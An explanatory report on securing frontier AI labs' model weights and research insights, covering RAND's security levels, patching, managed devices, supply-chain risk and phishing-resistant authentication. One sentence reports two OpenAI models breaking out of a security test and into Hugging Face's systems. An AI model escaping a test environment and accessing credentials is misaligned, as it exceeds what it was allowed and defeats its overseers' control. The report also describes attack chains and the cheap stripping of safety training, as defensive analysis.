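# Security controls for protecting frontier AI development: cheap measures, costly ones, and the human factor

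## What does an AI company have to protect, and from whom?

Frontier AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Criminals, rivals and foreign governments want these companies' model weights and algorithmic insights. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without its maker's restrictions. Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. A security control is any technical, physical or organisational measure that makes an attack on these assets harder, rarer or easier to detect. Controls range from settings that an administrator can switch on to guarded buildings with no connection to the internet.

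### The argument of 2022

In May 2022 Jeffrey Ladish and Lennart Heim made a short case for such controls in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. Ladish worked on the security team at Anthropic. Heim worked on AI governance at GovAI, a research organisation, and told readers that he had never worked full-time in security. Near the end they named some "low-hanging fruit": up-to-date devices and software, end-to-end encryption (only the participants' devices hold the keys, so the service carrying the messages cannot read them) and strong multi-factor authentication (a login that asks for more than a password). Around that list they made four claims:

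- Cheap controls of this kind give a high return.
- Robust security requires investment and difficult tradeoffs.
- People are usually the weak point of an information system.
- Training and background checks are therefore essential.

They gave no figures for any of these. The post was an appeal to start early, and they wrote that awareness of threats and investment in secure infrastructure mattered more to them than any specific control. They thought that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to match people across most intellectual work, could threaten human survival, and they expected states to hack the companies developing it, along with their suppliers and even policy researchers. Good security would make it harder for an incautious group to steal such a system and would ease the competitive pressure on the companies themselves.

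The "therefore" in the last claim is somewhat doubtful, because people fail in more than one way. An employee may be deceived or manipulated into giving an attacker access (social engineering), or may deliberately misuse legitimate access (a malicious insider). Training mainly addresses the first problem, and background checks mainly address the second. Ladish and Heim described three recent attacks in some detail: the Pegasus phone spyware, the 2020 hijacking of Twitter accounts and the theft of data from the chipmaker Nvidia. By their account, the Twitter hackers manipulated a few employees, and the Nvidia hackers probably did much the same. None of the three attacks depended on a malicious insider, so they are no evidence for background checks.

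Readers raised other objections when *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* appeared on LessWrong, a related site. One commenter doubted that any company could stop a state's hackers without a state's help, and pointed out that even American intelligence agencies have failed to keep out every mole. Ladish and Heim had conceded much of this, calling defence against ordinary criminals difficult and defence against states extremely difficult. Another commenter agreed about the difficulty but thought it hardly mattered, because little of the research that advances AI spreads through espionage. That is a fair point about ideas, which also travel in papers and with people who change jobs, but it applies less to the weights of a closed model, which no researcher publishes.

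### Weights and insights

RAND, an American research institute, has studied the two assets separately. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) covers weights, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) extends the same framework to research knowledge.

Training a frontier model is very expensive, but the result is one set of files, the weights, and a thief who copies them avoids that expense. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use the stolen model, the thief needs its architecture, which he may be able to infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run it, which RAND estimated in 2024 would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The maker's safeguards would not stop him for long. In a February 2024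 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish reported that his research group had removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2, a model with public weights, for a few hundred dollars.

Weight files also have properties that help a defender. They run to terabytes, so a company has a better chance of noticing or blocking an attempt to copy them. Most people who work with a model never need to read its weights and can use it through an interface that doesn't give them the file. RAND's benchmark for the second of its five levels of protection already requires weights to stay on servers and off local devices. That rules out whole categories of attack on endpoints, the laptops and phones that people work on.

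No such rule is available for insights, which sit in code on developers' machines, in design documents, chat threads and slides, and in people's memories. A single training recipe can exist as code, as a document and as something its inventors know, and be stolen in any of these forms. Participants in a RAND workshop told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or casual talk at a party. Many techniques also have to be shared with many engineers to be useful.

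Weights and insights also differ in what they give a thief. Stolen weights provide one working model immediately, while a stolen insight can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. These improvements compound. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, a nearly threefold gain in efficiency each year. But the thief needs chips, data and engineers to use an insight, or a buyer who has them. Some insights also lose their value within weeks because somebody else discovers the same thing. A poorly equipped thief should therefore prefer the weights, while a state with its own AI industry has good reason to want both.

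### How an intrusion runs

Attackers usually have to use several techniques in sequence to get what they want, and most intrusions over a network go through roughly the same stages.

The attacker first gains a **foothold** in some device or account, often one of little value in itself. The breach of LastPass, a company that stores passwords for its customers, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. According to RAND, a fix for that flaw had existed for more than two years. Installing it would have blocked the attacker's way in, and a rule barring personal computers from company systems might have done the same.

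**Stolen credential.** Next the attacker wants a credential, which is anything that proves identity to a system, such as a password, key or session token. Malware on the first device may capture one, or an employee may be tricked into giving one away, in which case the stolen credential is itself the foothold. Multi-factor authentication works at this stage because a password alone no longer opens the account.

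Intruders can rarely reach the model weights through one ordinary account, so they look for accounts and machines with wider access. Defenders can give each account only the permissions its owner needs, divide the network into zones and watch for unusual behaviour.

The last step is **exfiltration**, in which the intruder copies the data out. A company can limit how fast data leaves the protected machines, keep few copies of it, and set alarms on large transfers.

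The hacking group Lapsus$ went through these stages at Nvidia in 2022. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish said the group first got in purely by social engineering, then moved across the company's networks and stole source code and 71,000 employee usernames and passwords. It used no zero-day, a software flaw for which no fix exists when it is first exploited. Ladish said it was only a slight exaggeration to call the group teenagers.

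A control that breaks the chain at any stage stops that intrusion, but not one that follows a different chain. RAND stresses that strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another. If a forgotten copy of the weights sits on a poorly guarded machine, a thief can take it without facing the defenses around the main store. Some thefts also skip the early stages. A malicious insider has a device and a valid credential from the first day of employment, and a researcher can leak an unpublished method by explaining it to a stranger at a conference, with no computer involved.

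### Five classes of attacker, five levels of protection

The protection a company needs depends on who is attacking. RAND sorts attacks into five classes by the people, time and money behind each operation, and matches each class with a security level, SL1 to SL5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the classes and added a second set of levels for insights. The last column of the table gives examples of controls from the second set.

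| Class and level | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget for the operation | Controls at the matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Multi-factor authentication, disk encryption |
| 2 | Individual professional hackers | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Managed devices, security training |
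| 3 | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | New-hire screening, monitoring for insider threats |
| 4 | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | 100 people with varied skills, one year | Up to $10 million | Travel restrictions, searches on leaving secure areas |
| 5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | Cleared personnel, no remote work on insights |

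An operation's budget grows a millionfold from class 1 to class 5. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 class 4 operations a year, while class 5 covers only the handful they care about most.

Class 3 awkwardly combines insiders and criminal syndicates. An insider usually has far less money and hacking skill than a syndicate, but starts with access that the syndicate would have to work to gain. RAND put them together because a robust defence against either takes a similar investment, even though the measures only partly overlap.

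The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL3 has also done everything in SL1 and SL2. The levels for insights come on top of those for weights, and a company may reasonably aim higher for one asset than for the other. RAND words its claims more cautiously at the higher levels. It says that a system at SL1 "can likely thwart" its attackers, but that one could "plausibly" claim that a system at SL5 thwarts most of them. In 2024 RAND judged that companies could not yet reach SL5 for weights and expected that they would need help from the national security community to do so.

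A few controls don't fit into levels as neatly as the table suggests. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list disk encryption, which makes the contents of a lost or stolen device unreadable, among the basics that level 1 adopts from the work on weights. But the 2024 benchmark placed it at SL2, and their own level 2 requires it on every device that stores insights. Training starts with a basic introduction for new staff at SL1 and becomes periodic and mandatory at SL2. Compartmentalisation, which limits each person to the information their work requires, begins informally at level 2 and becomes stricter at higher levels. "Cleared personnel" are people who have passed government-style vetting or an equivalent check.

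On this scale, most of the cheap controls that Ladish and Heim recommended in 2022 belong to the lowest levels. Their high return comes from stopping amateurs and opportunists with perhaps $10,000 to spend, though higher levels still need them as a foundation. Background checks are introduced at level 3, along with the insiders they are supposed to catch. RAND warns that SL2 does not account for insiders at all, although they are among the biggest risks to a company at that level. A company that adopts only the cheap controls has therefore done little about the risk from its own staff.

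All of this rests on expert judgment. For the 2026 levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 specialists, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten separately. They also interviewed eight experts at greater length. The specialists rated how feasible each route of attack was for each class of attacker, and how well defences could limit it. The researchers then compared the two ratings and adjusted levels that looked too weak or too strong. Of the 44 routes on the final list, 38 come from the study of weights and six are new, including shoulder surfing and drawing out secrets in conversation. Only one of the 20 specialists was listed as an expert in AI research, which is a thin basis for judging how much strict controls would burden researchers.

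The evidence for the attack routes is stronger than the evidence for the security levels. RAND found real attacks or close analogues for nearly all of the 38 routes in its original list, but neither team measured whether a company at a given level withstands the attackers that level is meant to stop. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the higher levels. Some of those RAND consulted in 2024 thought SL3 was enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a class 5 operation.

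### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025, though intruders had got into leading AI companies in other ways, for instance through Microsoft's email systems. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a security test and into Hugging Face, a provider of open-source AI tools, according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI Models Escaped and Hacked a Company in Cybersecurity Test Gone Wrong*. Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to internal datasets and credentials, but the article doesn't mention any stolen weights.

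Leaks are another matter. RAND counted one or perhaps two leading models whose weights had escaped for good, citing press reports on a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Anyone with permitted access can leak a file without an intruder being involved, so these cases do not contradict the later finding about theft.

The clean record is weak evidence of good security. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and advanced intruders often stay hidden for years. A thief would also copy the weights, leaving the originals in place. The companies' own defences don't offer much reassurance either. In early 2024, Ladish guessed in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that most leading labs were between SL2 and SL3. Two years later, the *International AI Safety Report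 2026* still described uneven commitments across the industry. Some developers had committed to protecting their weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others had made no public security commitment.

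## How much protection do up-to-date devices and software give?

Ladish and Heim counted up-to-date devices and software among the easy security gains. An update closes flaws that attackers may already know how to use, and it often requires only a restart. But an update can't close a flaw until a fix exists, so the protection depends on who finds the flaw first, how quickly the vendor fixes it, and how quickly users install the fix.

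### From discovery to repair

Most flaws are programming mistakes that nobody notices, sometimes for years. A researcher who discovers one normally reports it privately to the software's maker. The maker writes and tests a fix, or patch, and publishes it with a notice listing the versions at risk. Users must then install the patch, and some never do. Attackers can begin exploiting the flaw at any point after someone discovers it.

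If attacks begin before a patch exists, the flaw is a zero-day and updating does not protect against it. In a 2022 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nova DasSarma, then lead systems architect at Anthropic, described a zero-day in Apple's iMessage that a state had used to break into phones without any action by their owners. The only defences she could suggest were to give phones access to almost nothing or to have no phones. She thought either would be very hard for an organisation of any size without a strong security culture.

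Publishing a patch helps attackers as well as users, because attackers can compare the program before and after the patch to work out what was wrong with the old version. That takes skill, but much less than finding an unknown flaw in millions of lines of code. According to *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the annual report of Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, at least four groups probably exploited a flaw in the business software SAP NetWeaver before SAP issued a patch in April 2025. Six more groups began exploiting it afterwards, and prompt patching could have kept out only those six.

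### Exposure in device-days

Suppose a company has 2,000 laptops with the same flaw, and a working exploit appears two days after the patch. A laptop patched on day *t* is open to attack for *t* − 2 days, or not at all if *t* is 2 or less. If every laptop updates on day 30, the total exposure is 2,000 × 28 = 56,000 device-days. If every laptop updates on day 3, the total is 2,000 × 1 = 2,000 device-days, or 1/28 as much.

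Laptops don't all update on the same day. If the faster company's updates arrive evenly over six days, the average delay is still three days, but the later updates raise its total to about 2,700 device-days. Spreading the slower company's updates over 60 days hardly changes its total.

The timing of the exploit matters more. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a shorter summary of the Mandiant report, put the mean time to exploit a flaw at an estimated minus seven days, meaning that exploitation typically began a week before the patch. The table adds that case and shows the chance that attackers get into at least one laptop, using an invented risk of 1 in 10,000 for each day a device is exposed.

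| Exploit appears | Every laptop updates on day 30 | Every laptop updates on day 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days after the patch | 56,000 device-days, over 99% chance of a break-in | 2,000 device-days, 18% chance |
| 7 days before the patch | 74,000 device-days, over 99% chance | 20,000 device-days, 86% chance |

Fast updating cuts exposure by 54,000 device-days in both rows. In the second row, that reduction is no longer enough to keep attackers out, because a fleet of this size gives them many chances in the week before anyone can patch.

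The calculations are based on the assumptions that every laptop runs the flawed software, that attackers can reach all of them, and that every day is equally dangerous. In practice, attacks tend to surge after a flaw is made public, so unpatched days are more dangerous early on. The calculations also leave out intruders who got in before the update, whom a patch doesn't remove.

### Exploits and patching in the 2026 figures

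Attackers now get in through software flaws more often than by any other route, according to two large annual reports. Verizon found that 31% of breaches began that way, up from 20% a year earlier (Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*). Its data cover incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, and for the first time in the report's 19 years, stolen credentials were not the most common route (Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR*, 2026). Mandiant's figure for 2025 is 32% of the investigations in which it could identify how the attackers got in.

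These figures also give a rough upper limit on how many intrusions updating can prevent. About two thirds of intrusions start some other way, and some of the remaining third involve zero-days. The three flaws that Mandiant saw exploited most often in 2025, in products from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft, were all zero-days when the attacks began.

Organisations have meanwhile become slower to patch. Verizon put the median time to patch a flaw fully at 43 days, up from 32, according to CyberScoop. The American cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to use, and the more than 13,000 organisations in Verizon's study fully fixed only 26% of them, down from 38%. The difference between Mandiant's minus seven days and Verizon's 43 is not a typical exposure time, because Mandiant's figure is a mean, which a few long-running zero-days can drag down, and Verizon's is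 a median across a different set of flaws.

Most of this concerns servers and network equipment. In Mandiant's breakdown of techniques, attackers exploited an internet-facing application in 27.7% of cases and a flaw in a program on a user's device in just 0.2%. Users opening a malicious file accounted for 16.5%. Perhaps automatic updates have made laptops and phones harder to exploit, or perhaps attackers find it easier to fool their owners; we can't tell from these figures. Either way, a company that updates its laptops promptly but neglects its firewalls has the wrong priorities. Firewalls and similar devices are also harder to update, because restarting one may disconnect the whole office. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, a list of basic security practices from an association of AI companies, recommends patch management for critical development environments and the systems that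 connect to them.

How much AI contributed to the rise is less clear. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) said that AI was cutting the time to attack from months to hours. But CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reported that Verizon's researchers blamed the increase more on slow patching than on AI. Kutscher also did not consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches. All of these data end in 2025, before the most striking case occurred.

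### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is the programming language used by roughly 70% of websites whose server language is known. On 21 October 2026, its developers patched two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) recounts that a developer saw the first signs of one of these flaws in 2024, while repairing something else. If PHP ran out of memory at the wrong moment, it could leave data half-built and later treat it as complete. Nobody found a practical way to attack this. Every proposed repair would have broken other software or caused new problems, and the work stalled repeatedly. The security firm Calif began an audit on 30 July 2026 and reported a working attack on 11 August. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying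 problem that day.

Calif's researchers used an AI model, but a human decided where it should look, according to the consultant Daniel Card in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*. With the model's help, the researchers turned a weakness that experts had treated as theoretical for two years into a usable attack within twelve days. Maintainers have long put off fixing flaws that looked too difficult to exploit, but they can no longer count on having years to return to them.

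The patch took another ten weeks, and details leaked before its release. The flaws' catalogue numbers began circulating on 20 October, and Calif posted a video of its attack by mistake. The developers brought the release forward by a day, but the software supplier Chainguard published repaired builds more than six hours before it. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) reported the Foundation's complaint that attackers could analyse the fix while most users could not yet install it. Chainguard did not set off the attacks, however. *PHP2Shell*, an analysis by the web-traffic filtering company Fastly, dates the first scanning tool named after the flaws to almost four hours before Chainguard's release.

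Somebody tried to exploit the flaw on 17 October, four days before the patch, on a decoy server that Amazon runs to attract attackers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*. The internet company Cloudflare counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before publication, tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and eventually millions. An organisation that took Verizon's median of 43 days would have finished patching on 3 December. Cybernews' *PHP releases emergency patches for critical remote code execution flaws* reported that by then PHP had issued another round of security releases, one of which fixed 18 numbered flaws.

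Yet the damage was small, even though the scanning service Censys counted more than 34.4 million PHP installations still vulnerable on 23 October (Root.cz, *Miliony pokusů o zneužití chyby PHP2Shell, úspěšné napadení zatím nikdo nepotvrdil*). Three weeks after the patch, ITPro had reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mainly through Palo Alto firewalls whose administration pages were open to the internet. A security researcher quoted in TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026) partly credited a standard protection that shuffles the layout of a program's memory so that attackers can't predict where anything is. Many of the published exploits, some written with AI, did not work reliably on real systems.

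So other defences gave more time to people who patched late. Card's advice to keep administration pages off the internet costs little and works before a patch exists. Some organisations took their websites down until they could update. PHP's *News Archive* (2026) suggested switching off one feature to guard against a related flaw that had no patch until November.

Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) reported that 73% of PHP installations were running unsupported versions, so some users had no normal update to install. Keeping software up to date includes replacing it before its maker stops fixing it.

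### Company-managed devices

A company can't shorten its exposure much if each employee decides when to update. With managed devices, the company owns the laptops and phones and enrols each one in a central service that can change settings and check that they stay changed.

Forcing updates is the most useful of these powers. The service sets a deadline, after which the laptop installs the patch and restarts even if the user would rather wait. It can also block laptops that are still out of date from company systems.

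Disk encryption and remote wiping protect data on lost and stolen machines. Encryption does nothing against malware on a laptop in use, because the system decrypts files for any program running under the user's account. A wipe command takes effect only when the laptop next connects, and a careful thief will keep it offline, so wiping is best used as a supplement to encryption.

Allowing only approved software to run blocks unfamiliar programs, including malicious files that someone opens by mistake. A strict list would constantly interrupt researchers, who run new code all day. It suits the servers that hold model weights much better, since they need only a few programs.

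In her 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, DasSarma recommended a uniform fleet of company-controlled machines with encrypted disks and locked-down software. If everyone has a centrally secured MacBook, she said, a flaw in Windows can't hurt the company. Administrators also have only one kind of machine to test and repair. But a zero-day in macOS would expose every laptop at the same time. For most companies a uniform fleet is probably worth that risk, because a mixed fleet has more flaws to track and an intruder often needs only one weak machine.

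She also wanted to keep personal activities off company hardware. If someone picks up malware while shopping on a personal computer, the attacker gains access to a machine one step away from the company.

The 2022 LastPass breach is a test of this advice because that extra step was missing. According to LastPass, the attackers targeted one of the four engineers who had access to the keys to its cloud backups. They broke into the engineer's home computer through the outdated media software, recorded the master password as the engineer typed it, and opened a company vault containing the keys. They then copied backups of customer data, including encrypted password vaults.

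The patch for the media software was more than two years old by then, so a deadline of three days rather than thirty for installing updates would have made no difference. LastPass did not control the computer and could not make anyone update it. A managed laptop with a list of approved programs would probably not have had a media server on it. Allowing the vault to open only on managed devices would have helped even more, because the password would have been useless on the home computer. Disk encryption and remote wiping would not have helped, since nobody stole the machine.

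However, company ownership alone did not keep a laptop secure. The attack used information from an earlier intrusion through another engineer's company laptop. A well-maintained laptop also does not help once an attacker has stolen a login session and can use it from elsewhere.

### When the update is the attack

The main objection to rapid updating is that it lets outsiders put code on every machine, so an attacker who controls an update can break in without exploiting a software flaw.

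AI developers are particularly exposed to this because their projects use many packages, which are pieces of shared code from public collections such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Each package may bring in others. DasSarma described a malicious update to one npm package in 2022 that checked whether it was on a Russian or Belarusian computer and, if so, erased the hard drive. Many other projects included the package, so their users received the update without choosing it. Package compromises also affected AI companies in 2026.

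Developers can protect themselves by **pinning** versions. A file in the project records the exact version of every package, usually with a cryptographic fingerprint of its contents. The installer then ignores newer releases and rejects any file whose fingerprint doesn't match, so a malicious release can't enter until somebody changes the pin. But a pinned package also keeps its old flaws, and if nobody reviews the pins, the project gradually becomes outdated, like the engineer's media software.

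Delayed adoption is a compromise in which the company automatically accepts new releases, but only after they have been public for, say, a week. This works when other users or security firms spot a malicious release and the collection's operators remove it within that time. It fails against a backdoor that stays hidden longer, and it would stop working if everyone waited and nobody inspected new releases in the meantime.

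The risk of waiting depends on what the update contains. For the 2,000 laptops in the earlier example, a week's delay adds 14,000 device-days of exposure if attackers already have an exploit for a flaw the update fixes, but none if the update only adds features. Overall, Mandiant's breakdown supports updating quickly, since internet-facing flaws were involved in 27.7% of cases and compromised software supply chains in 1.5%. But those figures are averages across many industries, and a company that installs new packages every day probably faces a higher supply-chain risk than most.

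A sensible rule is therefore to install security fixes for operating systems, browsers and anything facing the internet within days, or within hours if attacks have begun. A small group of machines can get each update first, in case it breaks something. New releases of third-party packages can wait a week unless they repair a flaw that matters to the project. That exception needs a named person who can lift the delay the same day, after checking the release against the maker's security notice. Without such a person, a company that held back PHP updates for a week in October would have been unpatched during millions of attempted attacks.

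## Why does strong multi-factor authentication stop phishing, and what gets round it?

Patching a laptop does not stop its owner from typing a password into a fake website. Multi-factor authentication limits the damage, usually by also requiring something the person has, such as a phone. Ladish and Heim recommended *strong* multi-factor authentication. The word "strong" matters because a good fake site can collect most second factors along with the password. Phishing-resistant authentication avoids this by using a proof that works only on the genuine site.

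### What an attacker has to obtain

| Login method | What the attacker needs | Can a fake site collect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Password alone | The password | Yes |
| Password and text-message code | The password, and a fresh code from the user or from a hijacked phone number | Yes |
| Password and app code | The password, and a current code or the secret that generates the codes | Yes |
| Password and push approval | The password, and one tap by the user | Yes, if the user believes the login is their own |
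| Hardware key | The physical key, plus a password or PIN | No |
| Passkey on a phone or laptop | The device and a way to unlock it, or control of the account that copies passkeys between devices | No |

An attacker may persuade a phone company's staff to move someone's number to a new SIM card, and so receive the login codes sent to it by text message. In a conference talk, the Google engineer Milka described practical weaknesses in text-message and email checks, and evidence that attackers had begun collecting people's responses to them.

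App codes don't depend on the phone company. The app and the site share a secret, and both use it and the current time to compute the same six digits, usually every 30 seconds. Push approval is convenient because the user only taps "yes" on a phone, but an attacker who has the password can keep sending requests until a tired or confused employee accepts one. Some systems therefore make the user type a number shown on the login page. This protects against repeated requests but not against a fake site, which can display the same number.

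Hardware keys and passkeys use the same method and differ mainly in where they keep the secret. A hardware key keeps it in a chip that does not export the secret. Many passkeys synchronise through an account with Apple, Google or another provider, so losing a phone is less of a problem, but that account also needs strong protection.

### A FIDO2 login, step by step

FIDO2 is the open standard behind hardware keys and passkeys. Each credential consists of two linked numbers: a private key that can sign a message and a public key that can check the signature but can't produce one. Suppose an employee uses a hardware key at examplelab.com.

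1. **Registration.** The site sends a random number. The employee touches the device, which generates a new key pair for examplelab.com alone. It keeps the private key and sends the public key to the site, which stores it with the employee's account.
2. **Challenge.** At each later login, the site sends a new random number.
3. **Address.** The browser writes a short record containing that number and the true address of the page the employee is on. It also refuses to request a credential that belongs to a different site.
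4. **Signature.** The employee touches the device again, and it signs the record.
5. **Check.** The site tests the signature against the stored public key. It also confirms that the record contains the number it has just sent and its own address.

The signature is Sign(*k*, *A* ‖ H(*C*)), where *k* is the private key, *C* is the browser's record and H(*C*) is a cryptographic fingerprint of that record. *A* is data from the device, including a fingerprint of the site's name, and ‖ joins the two pieces of data end to end. Changing one character of the address in *C* changes H(*C*), so the signature no longer matches.

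### The same fake site against both logins

An attacker sets up examplelab-login.com, which looks just like the real login page and relays everything between the employee and the real site. The employee types a password, and the fake site forwards it. The real site then prompts for a code, so the fake site does too. The employee types in the six digits shown in a phone app, and the attacker submits them a few seconds later. Because the password is right and the code is still current, the real site opens a session and sends the attacker a session token, which keeps a browser logged in without the password being entered again.

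The code doesn't stop phishing because it contains no information about which site the employee typed it into. Making it expire faster would not help much, since the relay is automatic.

An employee with a FIDO2 key may be fooled just as easily, but the attack fails. If the fake page requests the credential for examplelab.com, the browser refuses because the page has a different address. If the page requests a credential for examplelab-login.com, the device doesn't have one. Even if the device signed for the fake page, the signed record would contain the fake address and the real site would reject it. The attacker can't correct the address without the private key, which never leaves the device.

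This protection works only if the browser hasn't been compromised. Malware on an employee's laptop can wait for the employee to log in and then use the open session, so strong authentication doesn't replace the patching and device management described in the previous section.

### Google's and Microsoft's measurements

The best-known measurements come from *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019), a year-long study by Google, New York University and the University of California, San Diego. The study tested fourteen kinds of extra check against more than 350,000 real attempts to hijack Google accounts. Google required these checks only when a login or account recovery request looked suspicious.

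*How Effective Is Basic Account Hygiene at Preventing Hijacking?* (2019) gives results for the two most common methods. Text-message codes helped block 100% of automated bots, 96% of bulk phishing and 76% of targeted attacks. Prompts on the user's phone helped block 100%, 99% and 90%, respectively. Google (2019) reported in its own summary that just adding a recovery phone number to an account blocked up to 66% of the targeted attacks.

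Targeted attacks matter most for an AI company, and a 10% failure rate against them adds up across employees. If an attacker targets ten employees and each attempt succeeds independently at Google's rates, the chance of getting into at least one account is 94% with text-message codes (1 − 0.76¹⁰) and 65% with phone prompts (1 − 0.9¹⁰). These figures are only a rough guide, since the study covered ordinary account holders in the 2010s, but they show why a method that works well for one person may not protect a whole company.

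Microsoft's study of business accounts, *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023), started with accounts that had shown suspicious activity between April and September 2022. Specialists reviewed a sample of the logs to determine which accounts attackers had entered. The researchers then used random samples of all accounts to scale those counts up to the whole population.

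They estimated that attackers had compromised 0.0079% of accounts with multi-factor authentication and 1.0071% of those without it. The reduction in risk is therefore 1 − 0.0079/1.0071, or 99.2%. They also reported that over 99.99% of protected accounts stayed secure during those five months, but this figure is less informative because nearly 99% of unprotected accounts did too.

A smaller sample better shows how multi-factor authentication holds up against a determined attacker. Meyer and colleagues found 7,861 accounts with multi-factor authentication whose leaked passwords attackers had definitely tried to use. The second factor protected 98.6% of them, and attackers got into the other 113 or so. Text-message codes failed in 1.66% of cases, and Microsoft's authenticator app failed in just under 1%.

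These results are good evidence for turning on any second factor, but weaker evidence of how much it helps, because nobody assigned the protection at random. An administrator who requires a second factor probably takes other precautions too. The researchers all worked for Microsoft, which sells the product they tested. The study has no results for hardware keys, so a company can't use it to estimate how much it would gain by moving from an app to a key.

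### Twilio and Cloudflare

A phishing campaign in the summer of 2022 came closer to providing that comparison. The attackers texted employees of many technology companies links to copies of their employers' login pages. The security firm Group-IB later found that the campaign had collected 9,931 sets of login details from more than 130 organisations, along with 5,441 authentication codes.

Twilio, which sends text messages and login codes for other businesses, was among the victims. Some of its employees entered their login details on a fake page, and the attackers used those details to reach internal systems. Twilio eventually found that the attackers had accessed the data of 209 customers and 93 users of its authentication app.

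Cloudflare described a very similar attack on its own staff. At least 76 employees received the messages within a minute, and three typed their passwords into the fake page. The page then asked for a code from an authenticator app. Cloudflare's employees used FIDO2 hardware keys instead of codes, and the attackers could not log in with the passwords alone.

People at both companies believed the fake page, but the stolen details were enough to get in at only one. This was not a controlled experiment, and the companies differed in other ways. Cloudflare's security did not depend on all 76 people recognising the message as a fake. The phishing page would later have offered victims remote-control software to install, which a hardware key does not prevent. Cloudflare said that none of its staff got that far and that its endpoint protection would have blocked the program.

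Google has a longer record with security keys. It said in 2018 that it had seen no reported or confirmed takeovers of employees' work accounts since it began requiring keys in early 2017, when it was already a constant target. That record would not include undetected takeovers, but Google still has good reason to regard security keys as the strongest protection against phishing. Help Net Security's *How effective are login challenges at preventing Google account takeovers?* reported that view, along with a caution about bugs in some keys.

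### Ways round a strong login, and the cost of closing them

An attacker who can't defeat the key will look for another way into the account. The most common mistake is to leave a **weaker fallback** in place. If an employee can click "I don't have my key" and get a code by text message instead, a fake site can ask for that code, and the account is no safer than one protected by text-message codes alone.

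Removing the fallback closes this gap but locks out people who lose their keys. *How Effective Is Basic Account Hygiene at Preventing Hijacking?* reports a Google experiment in which 38% of users did not have their phone with them when asked for it. Doerfler and colleagues found that 52% of 1.2 million legitimate users failed to sign in when they met an extra check, although 97% got into their accounts within a short time. Those were consumers facing an unexpected check, and staff who use a key every week should manage better.

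Companies usually deal with lockouts by giving each person a spare key. If a company has 2,000 people, a key costs $50, and people lose 5% of keys each year, one key each would cost $100,000 and leave about 100 people locked out annually. Two keys each would cost $200,000, plus about $10,000 a year for replacements, but only around five people a year would lose both. That is very little money for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training a model. Distributing the keys and supporting their users may well cost more than the keys.

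Those five people will call the **help desk**, and so will attackers pretending to be them. If the help desk will reset a password and register a new second factor for anyone with a plausible story, an attacker needs nothing more. Clorox, the cleaning products maker, alleged in a 2025 lawsuit that its outside help desk, run by Cognizant, gave a caller new credentials in 2023 without checking who he was, and put the damage at $380 million. Cognizant disputed that it was responsible for Clorox's security.

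Before resetting an employee's access, a company can require proof that a caller can't easily fake, such as a visit to an office, or a call back to a number already on file followed by confirmation from the employee's manager. An employee who loses both keys while travelling may then lose a day's work. A company can accept that five times a year but would struggle to accept it 100 times, so spare keys also make strict resets practical by keeping such cases rare.

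Some accounts never get a second factor. In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that a group it attributes to Russian intelligence had read the email of some senior executives and of staff in its security and legal teams. The attackers had got in the previous November by trying common passwords on many accounts, including an old test account without multi-factor authentication. This happened even though Microsoft was then one of the main promoters of multi-factor authentication, and its researchers had published the 99.2% figure only months before the disclosure.

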